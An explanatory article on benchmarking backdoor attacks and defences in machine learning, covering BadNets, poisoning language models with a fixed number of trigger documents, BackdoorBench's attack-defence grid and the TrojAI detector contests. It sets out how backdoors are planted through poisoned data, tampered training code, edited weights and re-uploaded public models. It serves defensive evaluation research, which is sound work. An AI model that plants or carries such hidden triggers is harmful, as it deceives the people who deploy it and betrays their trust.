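# Public benchmarking dashboards for backdoor attacks and defences in machine learning

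## What is a backdoor attack, and what does a public table of attacks and defences show?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour planted by an attacker that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, called the trigger. The trigger may be a sticker in a photograph, a phrase in a prompt or a whole situation. Without it, the model works as its owner expects. Some research programmes call backdoors "trojans". Since 2017 researchers have published many ways to plant, find or remove backdoors, and most teams have tested their own method in their own setting. Public benchmarking dashboards are web pages that gather such results, usually in a table with attacks along one side and defences along the other, so that readers can look up which defence stopped which attack.

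### A stop sign and a page of gibberish

The standard example of a backdoor attack comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced backdoors in image classifiers. The researchers trained a network to sort photographs of US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. In the training data, they included pictures of stop signs with a yellow square roughly the size of a Post-it note and labelled them "speed limit". The trained network classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3% on average, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered pictures. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

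The attack is hard to catch because the gap between 89.3% and 90.0% is so small. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays somebody else to train a model, tests it on held-out pictures, and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. None of those pictures has a yellow square on it, so the test cannot reveal the backdoor. The average hides a drop in accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. But a customer without a clean version of the model for comparison would have little reason to suspect tampering. The backdoor also partly survived retraining for a new task. After the team retrained the network's last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, the network classified 74.9% of unmarked signs correctly but only 61.6% of marked ones.

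In a language model, the trigger is usually a piece of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts). They added to the training text a fixed number of documents containing a trigger phrase followed immediately by random gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the phrase and ordinary prose otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

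### How a backdoor gets in

Both examples rely on data poisoning, the corruption of training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. The most common rates in the literature are 1% and 5%, according to *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on defences by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025). The rate may be the wrong measure for language models. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, it fell from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest, but the attack worked about equally well, so the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share.

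The traffic-sign attack was a dirty-label attack, meaning that the altered pictures carried false labels. Anyone inspecting the data might notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign. A clean-label attack leaves the labels correct. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) did this using pictures that looked plausible for their class but were hard to classify, which pushed the model to rely on the trigger because it was easier to learn. A clean-label attack usually alters only pictures of the class it targets, which limits how much data the attacker can poison. Abad and colleagues point out that in CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in 100 classes, poisoning one entire class affects only 1% of the data.

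An attacker can also tamper with the training code instead of the data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, compromised the code that computes the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The altered code created poisoned examples during training, so the stored dataset stayed clean. The attacker did not need to observe the training run or have access to the finished model.

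The remaining route is to change the weights directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes an editing method that needed only 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts. It often reached success rates near 100% on two language models, with a negligible loss of ordinary performance. The report also describes how an attacker might reach victims by downloading a popular model from a public repository, planting a backdoor in it and uploading it again under a similar name.

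The attack route determines what a defender can examine. A defender who holds the poisoned data can search it for odd examples, but someone who has downloaded a model with edited weights can examine only the model.

### What a defender can do, and when

Before training, defenders try to find the bad data. Some methods pass the training examples through a network, look for a group that produces unusual internal activity, and discard it. During training, defenders assume that some of the data is bad and change the procedure so that the model does not learn to respond to the trigger. Anti-Backdoor Learning, for example, uses the loss on individual examples to pick out suspicious ones, then trains the model to forget them.

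After training, a defender can look for a backdoor in the model, repair the model, or leave it unchanged and reject suspicious inputs during use. Neural Cleanse, an early detector, reconstructs a pattern for each class that would push any picture into that class, and treats a class as suspect if its pattern is unusually small. Fine-Pruning repairs a model by removing neurons, the network's small computing units, which can work because the neurons that serve a backdoor often fire separately from those that do the ordinary work. STRIP screens inputs by blending each incoming picture with other pictures and checking whether the model's answer changes. If the answer stays the same whatever the mixture, a trigger is probably overriding the rest of the picture.

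A detector is a defence that only labels a model, a training example or an input as clean or suspect. A mitigation tries to remove or weaken a backdoor without confirmation that one exists. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that a detector can always miss something, and that a mitigation reduces accuracy somewhat even when the model was clean.

Each of these jobs requires access to a model or to data. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists whether each of 32 defences uses the suspect model, the poisoned training set or a small set of clean examples. Anti-Backdoor Learning needs the training set, while a repair method called I-BAU needs the model and some clean examples. A threat model describes what the attacker and defender each know, can see and can change, and two results should be compared only if their threat models match.

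### The two numbers in a cell

The first number measures how well the backdoor works, and the second how well the model does its proper job:

attack success rate (ASR) = triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output ÷ all triggered inputs tested

clean accuracy = ordinary inputs that the model gets right ÷ all ordinary inputs tested

Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define both measures as probabilities over a test set in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*. Read literally, their formula for the attack success rate also counts pictures that already belong to the attacker's target class. With ten classes of equal size, an accurate model with no backdoor would then score 10%, so careful evaluators exclude those pictures.

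Attackers and defenders both want high accuracy on clean images, but attackers want a high attack success rate and defenders want a low one. Judging an attack or a defence requires both numbers. For example, if a failed repair makes the traffic-sign network answer "warning sign" to every picture, its attack success rate is 0% because it never labels a marked stop sign as a speed limit, but the network is useless because it misclassifies every other kind of sign.

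Abad and colleagues tested a set of defences on CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over several attacks and network designs. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a defence called AIBD cut the attack success rate to 0.1%, but left the model with a clean accuracy of 2.9%. AIBD would still rank near the top of a table that showed only attack success rates. Abad and colleagues call this kind of failure "destructive". They call a defence "leaky" when it preserves clean accuracy but fails to stop the attack, as BadExpert did, with a clean accuracy of 82.1% and an attack success rate of 73.9%.

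These two measures can still miss errors on triggered inputs. A repaired network might classify the marked stop sign as a warning sign instead of a speed limit sign, which lowers the attack success rate even though the answer is still wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore add robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies correctly.

### Reading an invented table

The table below is invented, including its attacks, defences and numbers. The task is to sort pictures into ten classes. Filter deletes suspicious training examples before training. Prune switches off suspicious neurons in a finished model, and Reset overwrites most of a finished model's weights using a few clean pictures. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then clean accuracy, in per cent.

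| Invented attack (result with no defence) | Filter | Prune | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch: dirty-label, 5% poisoning rate (97 / 92) | 3 / 90 | 12 / 88 | 0 / 11 |
| Blend: clean-label, 0.5% poisoning rate (84 / 92) | 81 / 91 | 35 / 86 | |
| Edit: altered weights, defender receives only the finished model (99 / 91) | cannot exist | 22 / 89 | 1 / 74 |

The top left cell shows that Filter works well against the patch attack. With no defence, the attack succeeded on 97% of the pictures that carried the patch. After Filter, it succeeded on 3%, and the model lost two points of accuracy. Filter fails against the clean-label attack one row down, which still works on 81% of triggered pictures, presumably because its correctly labelled examples gave Filter little to detect.

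At the top right, Reset stops the patch completely, but the resulting model is right only 11% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

The blank cell means that nobody has run Reset against Blend, so a reader has no basis for treating it as zero or estimating it from the cells above and below. "Cannot exist" means that no test could produce a number, because Filter works on training examples and the defender in the Edit scenario never receives any. This is common in practice, and TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models because many organisations get theirs from vendors or public repositories and see little or none of the training data. If a dashboard leaves both kinds of cell white, readers can't tell which combinations are untested and which are impossible to test.

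Column averages are misleading here. Across the cells with numbers, the mean attack success rate is 42% for Filter, 23% for Prune and 0.5% for Reset, so ranking by this average puts Reset first even though it reduces accuracy the most. Filter is the best choice in the table for a defender who has the data and is worried about a visible patch. A defender who has only the model can choose between Prune, which leaves the attack working on about a fifth of the triggered pictures, and Reset, which lowers accuracy by 17 points.

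Some dashboards fold the two numbers into one score, and the way they do it matters. TrojAI's score for repairs, Fidelity, is a product:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) ÷ ASR before × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

The defence effectiveness rate that Wu and colleagues report instead subtracts the fall in clean accuracy from the fall in attack success rate, adds one and halves the result. A rise in either measure counts as zero. Filter against Patch does well on both scores, with 0.95 on Fidelity and 0.96 on the effectiveness rate. Reset against Patch gets 0.12 and 0.58, while Filter against Blend, which achieved almost nothing, gets 0.04 and 0.51. A defence that changes nothing scores 0 on Fidelity and 0.5 on the effectiveness rate, so a reader who takes Reset's 0.58 for a middling score will greatly overrate a ruined model.

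These scores suit repairs and other defences that produce a working model. A detector that only reports whether a model has a backdoor needs other measures, such as the share of backdoored models it catches and the share of clean models it wrongly flags.

### Why separate tables do not add up

Tables from existing papers cannot simply be combined, because each result depends on much more than the attack and defence tested. In CIFAR-100 experiments by Abad and colleagues, the attack success rate after applying one defence, Metasift, was 8.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 68.3% at a rate of 20%. Researchers who each tested only one of these rates could honestly reach opposite conclusions about the defence. Datasets, network designs and settings also differ between papers, and many papers omit the attack's success rate without a defence. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten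 times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences. Column headings can also mislead. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues use "clean accuracy" for the share of untriggered outputs in which the model does not switch from English to German. TrojAI measures how well a repaired language model has kept its abilities by its score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, and the two measures cannot be converted into each other.

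Four kinds of public resource are meant to address this problem. A catalogue of published evaluations, such as the spreadsheet Abad and colleagues compiled from their 183 papers, records what each team tested and under which assumptions. A collection of backdoored models gives different teams the same material. TrojAI's organisers, for example, trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. TrojAI also ran a sequestered contest, in which the organisers run submitted software on models its developers have never seen. The fourth kind is a full attack-defence table, such as BackdoorBench, for which one team tests every attack in a set against every defence in a set under common settings and publishes all the results.

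## How is a full attack-defence table produced?

A team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, built BackdoorBench by running attacks and defences itself instead of collecting published results. Researchers at the University of Maryland had already given several attacks the same test and found that published results depend heavily on test conditions.

### One test for every attack

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) began with four published ways of poisoning an image classifier. Two of these, Clean Label Backdoor (by Turner and colleagues) and Hidden Trigger Backdoor, plant backdoors. The other two, Feature Collision and Convex Polytope, need no trigger because they make the model misclassify one particular image chosen by the attacker.

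The team rebuilt each attack's original test, then changed one condition at a time. Each experiment ran 100 trials with randomly chosen pictures and classes, and the team counted how often the attack worked. Small changes had large effects. Randomly flipping and cropping the training pictures, a routine step in training image classifiers, cut the success of Feature Collision from 92% to 51% and of Convex Polytope from 88% to 19%. Hidden Trigger Backdoor fell from 69% to as low as 18% when the victim used ResNet-18, a popular network design, instead of the older design in the original test.

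The team then designed a common test in which every attack used the same randomly drawn pictures and the same number of altered examples. To limit visible changes, no pixel could shift by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. In one version, the victim takes a network already trained on other pictures and retrains only its last layer. In the other, the victim trains a network from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, with 500 poisoned pictures among the 50,000. The table gives success rates in per cent.

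| Attack | Original test, rebuilt | Last layer retrained, attacker knows the network | Last layer retrained, attacker does not know the network | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex Polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Clean Label Backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

Poisoning can still do harm despite these results. The limit on visible changes rules out attacks like the yellow square on the stop sign, and two newer attacks did much better, though neither was stronger in every test. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker knew the network and the victim retrained only the last layer, but only 2.3% of the time against networks trained from scratch, where Witches' Brew succeeded 26% of the time. On a harder dataset, again with training from scratch, Bullseye Polytope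 succeeded 44% of the time and Witches' Brew 32%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also run a public leaderboard, which accepts new attacks if entrants put their poisoned data online for others to check. In June 2026, it still listed only the six attacks from the paper, and it gave Feature Collision a success rate of 32% in one cell where the paper has 2%. The leaderboard includes no defences, so it covers only the attack side of an attack-defence table.

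### From code to web page

In the BackdoorBench code repository, each attack and each defence has its own script, and all the scripts share code for loading data, training and scoring. To fill the table cell for BadNets against Anti-Backdoor Learning on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack stage first puts a small white square in the corner of 5,000 training images and labels them as the attacker's target class. It then trains a network on all 50,000 images and saves the model together with the poisoned training and test images.

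The defence script then opens the saved files. Anti-Backdoor Learning trains a new model on the poisoned training pictures. A repair such as fine-tuning, which continues training on clean pictures, would instead start from the saved model and get 2,500 such pictures, 5% of the training set. Finally, the scoring code runs the resulting model on test pictures with and without the trigger. Every defence in a row starts from the same saved files, so a defence can't look good just because its inventors tested it on a weak backdoor.

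The team publishes the results on a leaderboard and the files behind them in a "model zoo". A visitor chooses a dataset, network, attack, defence and poisoning rate, then downloads the matching data and model. Someone with a new defence can then test it on the same backdoored models without rerunning the attacks. The journal version by Wu and colleagues, published in August 2025, covers 20 attacks and 32 defences, though the repository lists only 16 and 28. All of these attacks and defences are for images. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a separate benchmark for language models.

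Wu and colleagues choose classic methods and recent ones from leading conferences and journals, and leave out methods with so many steps or settings that they are hard to reproduce. This exclusion keeps the code manageable, but it also means that a defence may be absent because it is complicated, regardless of its merits.

The attacks fall under two threat models. In data poisoning, the attacker can change only the training data. In what the team calls the "training controllable" model, the attacker also runs the training. Six of the eight attacks in the 2022 version use data poisoning. The other two are WaNet, which slightly warps the whole picture as its trigger, and Input-aware, which generates a different trigger for each picture.

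On its website, the BackdoorBench team describes its shared conditions as "a realistic threat model", but that is doubtful for some cells in the table. Anti-Backdoor Learning works only if the defender controls the training run, and WaNet works only if the attacker does, yet the table includes a result for the pair. Presumably the defender trained on pictures that the attacker had prepared for a different training run. No real defender would be in that position, though the result may still help explain how the two methods work.

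### What stays fixed

Wu, Chen and colleagues list the settings for the 2022 version in the *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*. Most attacks share the same optimiser, number of passes through the data and target class. The random seed, the number from which a computer derives all its random choices, is 0 throughout, so that anyone can reproduce a run exactly. For settings particular to one method, the team uses the values its inventors recommended. Where they recommended none, the team looks for values that reproduce the published result in one setting, then keeps them for every other dataset, network and poisoning rate.

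In 2022, Wu and colleagues trained their networks without data augmentation, such as random flips and crops, to isolate the effect of each attack and defence. Schwarzschild and colleagues had found that augmentation weakens poisoning attacks, so some attacks may look stronger in BackdoorBench than they would against a model trained in the usual way. Training without augmentation also produced some poor models. With no attack, EfficientNet-B3 reached only 64.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.9% for PreAct-ResNet18, the network used in most of the team's charts.

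### Counting the cells

The 2022 version tested 8 attacks against 9 defences at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. It used five networks and four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a collection of German traffic signs called GTSRB, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The headline figure of 8,000 evaluations works only if "no defence" counts as a tenth column:

8 attacks × (9 defences + 1) × 5 rates × 5 networks × 4 datasets = 8,000

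Only 7,200 of these test an attack against a defence. The paper's introduction correctly says "up to" 8,000, since the supplement gives no results for two defences on VGG-19. They are missing because the team used a version of that network without batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the network's internal signals. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small disturbances, is unsuited to a network without such layers, and the other defence, DBD, gave unstable results on it. If the team left out both defences on all four datasets, 320 cells are missing.

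The main grid in the later version covers 12 attacks, 16 defences and four networks. The other implemented methods are available as code but are not in it.

12 attacks × 16 defences × 5 rates × 4 networks × 4 datasets = 15,360

With a "no defence" column, the total would be 16,320 evaluations. Wu and colleagues report 11,492, so between 25% and 30% of the grid is missing, and the 2024 preprint has no list of the gaps.

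The design suggests two likely causes for the missing cells. ANP and two other pruning defences, EP and BNP, rely on batch normalisation, but two of the four networks, ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16, normally use a different kind of layer. Leaving out those combinations would remove 1,440 cells. Clean-label attacks also run out of pictures to alter, so they can't reach rates of 5% and 10% on CIFAR-100, or even 1% on Tiny ImageNet, where one class is only 0.5% of the data. This rules out 640 cells for LC and SIG, the two clean-label attacks that the team analyses, though 60 of those are already covered by the first cause. Together the two causes would explain about 2,000 missing cells, roughly half the gap. The rest could be failed runs, runs that nobody attempted or something else, but readers can't tell which.

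### Squeezing a cell into one score

Suppose that a defence cuts the attack success rate from 99% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90%. Provided both measures fall, the defence effectiveness rate is:

(fall in attack success rate − fall in clean accuracy + 1) ÷ 2 = (0.94 − 0.03 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.955

Suppose a harsher defence stops the attack completely but cuts clean accuracy to 85%. Its score is (0.99 − 0.08 + 1) ÷ 2, which is also 0.955. The formula gives equal weight to a point of attack success and a point of accuracy, but most systems process far more ordinary pictures than triggered ones. On 10,000 ordinary pictures a day, the harsher defence adds 800 mistakes and the gentler one adds 300. The score leaves out how often attacks happen and how much damage a successful one does, which determine whether stopping the last 5% of attacks is worth the extra mistakes.

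The highest possible score also varies from row to row. If an attack succeeds 20% of the time with no defence, a perfect defence gets (0.20 − 0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.60. Scores are therefore hard to compare across attacks of different strengths, or across networks that differ in how easily they learn a backdoor.

Wu and colleagues also use the robust improvement rate, which replaces the fall in attack success with the rise in robust accuracy. Suppose the attacked model in the first example classified 1% of triggered pictures correctly. If the defended model gets 88% of them right, the new score is (0.87 − 0.03 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.92. If it gets only 50% right and assigns most of the others to a new wrong class, the score is 0.73. The defence effectiveness rate is 0.955 in both cases.

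### What the results show

Wu and colleagues draw two conclusions from the 2022 results that are hard to reconcile. In their overview, they write that most defences could weaken the backdoor without much harm to clean accuracy. But in their comparison of networks on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, they report that most defences failed to remove backdoors from PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG-19. The second conclusion looks better supported, because the first rests on charts of clean accuracy against attack success in which most points lie at a similar height. Height represents clean accuracy, so this pattern shows that the defences did little damage, not that they stopped the attacks.

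Some attacks are also harder to defend against than others. In the later version, Wu and colleagues found that most defences deal easily with BadNets, but most had low effectiveness scores on all four datasets against Blended, an attack from the same year that lays a faint second picture over the whole image. Tests against BadNets alone are therefore very weak evidence that a new defence is effective.

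The most surprising finding is that a higher poisoning rate sometimes made a backdoor easier to remove. Several defences that filter the training data did worse as the rate rose, because they missed more poisoned pictures. With other defences, attack success rose with the poisoning rate and then dropped sharply. Anti-Backdoor Learning, for example, sets aside 500 suspicious pictures on CIFAR-10 and makes the model unlearn them. Against the clean-label attack LC, none of the 500 was poisoned at a 5% rate, but all of them were at 10%. Against SIG, a clean-label attack whose trigger is a faint wave pattern, ANP removed 328 neurons at 5% and 466 at 10%. The team's explanation is that heavier poisoning makes poisoned examples stand out more.

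The team explains the effect of fine-tuning differently. Before fine-tuning, the model attacked with LC correctly classified 99% of the clean tuning images at a 5% poisoning rate and 92% at 10%. The worse fit at 10% leaves more for fine-tuning to change, and those changes may disrupt the backdoor.

All three examples use LC or SIG, which alter only pictures of the target class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures in each class, so at 10% the attacker has altered every picture of that class, leaving no unaltered ones for the model to train on. That alone could explain why the model's accuracy on clean pictures fell by seven points. However, the drop in attack success isn't limited to clean-label attacks. The supplement reports the same rise and fall for BadNets against a defence called NAD on two networks, but attack success kept rising on a third.

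Wu and colleagues repeated the poisoning-rate experiments with five random seeds and got almost the same curves, with small variations for most methods. Neural Cleanse was an exception because its first step sometimes missed the backdoor, so the final attack success rate for the same cell could be low or high. Anti-Backdoor Learning also varied widely at low poisoning rates. The main 2022 table has one run per cell, so its results for these two defences are unreliable.

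The table below shows where some defences did well and badly in the 2022 tests. Results by network are for CIFAR-10, and results by dataset are for PreAct-ResNet18. The poisoning rate is 5% unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Defence | Did well | Did badly or varied |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | MobileNetV3-Large | PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG-19 |
| Neural Cleanse | Most attacks on DenseNet-161 | Different outcomes with different random seeds |
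| ANP | All eight attacks on CIFAR-10 | SIG on EfficientNet-B3 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | All eight attacks on Tiny ImageNet | LC on CIFAR-10; unstable at low poisoning rates |
| Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, which filter training data | Results changed little between datasets | Attack success mostly rose with the poisoning rate, as it did with no defence |

Network design also affects the attacks. BadNets, LC, SSBA and the warping attack WaNet could not reliably plant a backdoor in EfficientNet-B3. The network also learned its ordinary task badly, so this result doesn't show that it is secure. If the attack success rate in a table row was already low before the defence, a low rate afterwards is little evidence that the defence worked.

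In the later version, most defences have much lower effectiveness scores on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with small pictures or few classes. This is a reason to be cautious about defences that their inventors tested only on CIFAR-10. But the comparison doesn't completely isolate the dataset's effect. In 2022 the team used a larger BadNets trigger on Tiny ImageNet, and attributed the attack's recovery there to the trigger's size.

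The number of classes also seems to affect how well a defence restores correct answers. The share of triggered pictures that the model put in a wrong class other than the attacker's was smallest on CIFAR-10, followed by GTSRB (43 classes), CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Wu and colleagues reason that the right answer is harder to recover when there are more wrong ones. Much of the pattern, though, comes from how accurate the network is without a backdoor. PreAct-ResNet18 with no backdoor is right on only 57.8% of Tiny ImageNet pictures, so even a perfect repair would leave it wrong on about 42% of triggered ones. Accuracy can't explain the whole pattern, because the same network is more accurate on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, yet GTSRB had the larger share of these errors.

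### The cost of a common setting

Testing methods in the same setting makes a comparison fair. The paper that introduced Convex Polytope compared it with Feature Collision, but Convex Polytope had a hard limit on how far each pixel could change, while Feature Collision had only a penalty for large changes. Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote that the two had never been compared "on a level playing field". In BackdoorBench, two repairs in the same row were at least applied to the same backdoored model.

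Many methods in a full table run under conditions for which nobody tuned them, so a bad result may reflect the chosen settings more than the method. For example, Anti-Backdoor Learning always sets aside 1% of the training data in this benchmark, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, only 50 training images are poisoned, so at least 450 of those 500 must be clean. A setting adapted to the poisoning rate might do better, but the defender would have to know or guess the rate.

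Wu and colleagues give two reasons for not tuning each method separately. First, a full search would take an enormous amount of computing, because most methods have several settings with no recommended range, and the best values vary with the dataset, network and opposing attack or defence. Second, they argue that a search would be misleading even if it were feasible. Somebody defending a real model has no rule for finding the best values, and a method that works only with perfect settings has a weakness that the table should show.

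The second argument is good for defences, because a defender usually doesn't know which attack has occurred, or whether one has occurred at all, and so can't keep adjusting the settings until the attack fails. It is weaker for attacks, because an attacker can often train trial models and keep the settings that work best. Fixed settings may therefore understate what a determined attacker could do, even without counting attacks built to defeat a particular defence.

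Some defences are much more sensitive to their settings than others. In tests on CIFAR-10 that varied one important setting for each defence, results for Anti-Backdoor Learning and I-BAU changed little. For the pruning defences ANP, CLP and EP, both attack success and clean accuracy changed a great deal. For NAD, a strong setting badly damaged accuracy and a weak one left the Blended attack working. A single number is therefore a reasonable summary for I-BAU but a poor one for ANP. A range in each cell would show readers how sensitive each defence is, but testing even three settings for every defence would increase the grid from 15,360 evaluations to 46,080.

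## How can a detector be tested on models its authors have never seen?

The TrojAI programme tested detectors on models it kept secret. BackdoorBench publishes its backdoored models, so developers can keep adjusting a defence until it does well on them. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in 2019 and paid teams from universities and companies to build detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, ran the tests. Between June 2020 and December 2024, TrojAI produced models for 27 contests, called rounds, each with its own leaderboard. Teams without IARPA funding could also enter.

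In most rounds, a detector examined one model at a time and estimated the probability that the model had a backdoor. The organisers knew which models had backdoors because they had made the models.

### Why the organisers rejected take-home tests

The TrojAI organisers kept the test models from the teams because they wanted detectors that a buyer could run automatically on a model from an outside developer. Reese and colleagues explain that if teams had received the models and sent back a list of answers, researchers could have intervened when their software performed poorly, or even solved the problem by hand. They could also have studied the models' inputs and outputs to learn how the backdoors behaved.

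Testing at NIST made more work for the teams, because a TrojAI detector had to run there without their help on as many as several hundred models. Research code often needs its author nearby to fix it. NIST published a working example that teams could adapt.

### From upload to leaderboard

A team packed its detector and all the software it needed into a container, a single file that should run the same way on any machine. The team then uploaded the container to Google Drive and shared it with NIST. Government policy barred incoming connections to the test machine, so a program on that machine checked the shared folder about every ten minutes and downloaded anything new.

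Teams could first try a smoke test, a quick run on a few models from the public training set to check whether the container started properly and produced readable answers. For the full test, NIST's program copied the container into a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own share of processors and memory and its own graphics card. The virtual machine had no network access while the detector ran, so the detector could not fetch data or send the secret models elsewhere. The isolation also protected NIST, which was running code it had not checked. Each team had to name a contact at its institution in case something unusual happened.

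When the run ended, the program copied out the answers, calculated the scores and updated the leaderboard page. It sent the logs only to the team that had submitted the container. One table on the page showed each team's best result, and another showed every submission.

### Training, test and holdout models

Most rounds had three sets of models. The organisers published the training set with the answers so teams could develop their detectors. They kept the test set secret and used it for the leaderboard. A team could submit roughly every 12 hours, depending on how busy the machine was.

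A team can learn about a secret test set by submitting its detector many times and keeping the changes that raise its score. The holdout set, which was also secret, let the organisers check for this, because a detector fitted to the test set should do noticeably worse on the holdout set.

For the official results, a container also had to be able to retrain its detector on a new set of similar models, because the organisers wanted software that would still be useful after the round. They also made the training sets smaller over time to encourage detectors that needed fewer examples. The first image round had 1,000 training models, while an October 2024 round on repairing language models had two.

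The table below groups the programme's 19,264 models by task.

| Type of model | Rounds | Models | Storage (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 | 1,042 |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 | 208 |
| Text tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering questions | 6 | 6,882 | 1,088 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 | 815 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 | 61 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 | 44 |

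Large language models made up 1% of the collection but took up a quarter of its storage. The first of the three rounds on large language models, in April 2024, had only 12 test models, and none of the three had a holdout set. The programme therefore provides much less evidence about large language models than one might expect from its total.

The backdoors varied with the task. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, one round used models that steered an agent across a grid to a goal while avoiding lava. When the trigger appeared, a backdoored model steered the agent into the lava. In object detection, a trigger could make the model overlook a single zebra in a herd. Several cybersecurity rounds used models that detect malicious files or network traffic. A backdoor in one of these could let an attacker's software through.

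### Making models with known answers

For the early image rounds, the organisers placed artificial traffic signs over photographs of streets. To plant a backdoor, they added a coloured polygon to some of the signs and changed the labels on those pictures. They also put the polygon on other kinds of sign but left those labels correct. This taught the model to change its answer only when the polygon appeared on the intended kind of sign, which made the backdoor harder to find. Other triggers worked only in one position or one colour, and some tinted the whole picture like a photo filter. A single model could have up to four triggers.

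The organisers then measured accuracy on examples with and without the trigger. They set aside another 28,235 models, some because they were not accurate enough and others as spares.

Clean models had to be accurate as well. If a network without a backdoor often confuses one sign with another, a detector may wrongly flag it as backdoored. In the first four image rounds, the models were more than 99% accurate. The organisers also trained models to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a trained network that has no backdoor. A small patch that fools a clean network can look much like a trigger. Even so, false alarms remained a major problem throughout the programme, and teams had to write filters to remove them.

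In the March 2021 round on sentiment, the organisers mistakenly labelled some models as clean that had been trained on poisoned data. Teams also solved that round immediately, and the organisers left it out of a later analysis.

How the organisers trained the models also affected which detectors did well. Networks trained from scratch start from different random weights, so their final weights are hard to compare. If an attacker instead fine-tunes a public model, a defender can compare the result with the original and look for odd changes. The organisers trained from scratch where practical, partly to make the task harder. They couldn't do this for large language models, so all the rounds on these models used fine-tuned ones.

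### Two ways to score a probability

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises a detector according to how much probability it gave to the wrong answer. If the detector's estimate is p, the penalty for each model is:

backdoored model: −ln(p)  
clean model: −ln(1 − p)

The score is the average penalty, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. In the early rounds, the target was half of that, 0.345.

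The programme later made ROC-AUC its main measure. To calculate it, take every possible pair of one backdoored model and one clean model. ROC-AUC is the share of pairs in which the detector gives the backdoored model the higher number, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. (The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of backdoored models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged.)

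The example below is invented. The middle column shows Detector 1's answers after the team "clipped" them, raising anything below 0.1 to 0.1 and lowering anything above 0.9 to 0.9.

| Model | Detector 1 | Detector 1, clipped | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, backdoored | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B, backdoored | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| C, clean | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| D, clean | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
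| **Cross-entropy** | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| **ROC-AUC** | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Detector 1 is right about three models but very confidently wrong about D, and that error accounts for nearly all of its penalty. Before clipping, it scores worse than a detector that always outputs 0.5. After clipping, it scores better, even though it still doesn't distinguish D from a backdoored model and its ROC-AUC is unchanged.

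TrojAI teams often made this kind of adjustment. In the September 2022 image round, one team cut its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 over a series of submissions, while its ROC-AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. In the December 2022 round, where the models classified PDF files as harmless or malicious, another team submitted a detector that output only two values, 0 and 0.92. It had the lowest cross-entropy in the round, 0.147, and a ROC-AUC of 0.958. If half of the 120 test models had backdoors, those scores match a detector that flagged all 60 backdoored models and 5 of the 60 clean ones. In that case, 92% of the flagged models had backdoors, so giving them all 0.92 minimizes cross-entropy. Another submission from the same team, with a wider range of outputs, ranked the models better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.992, but had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244.

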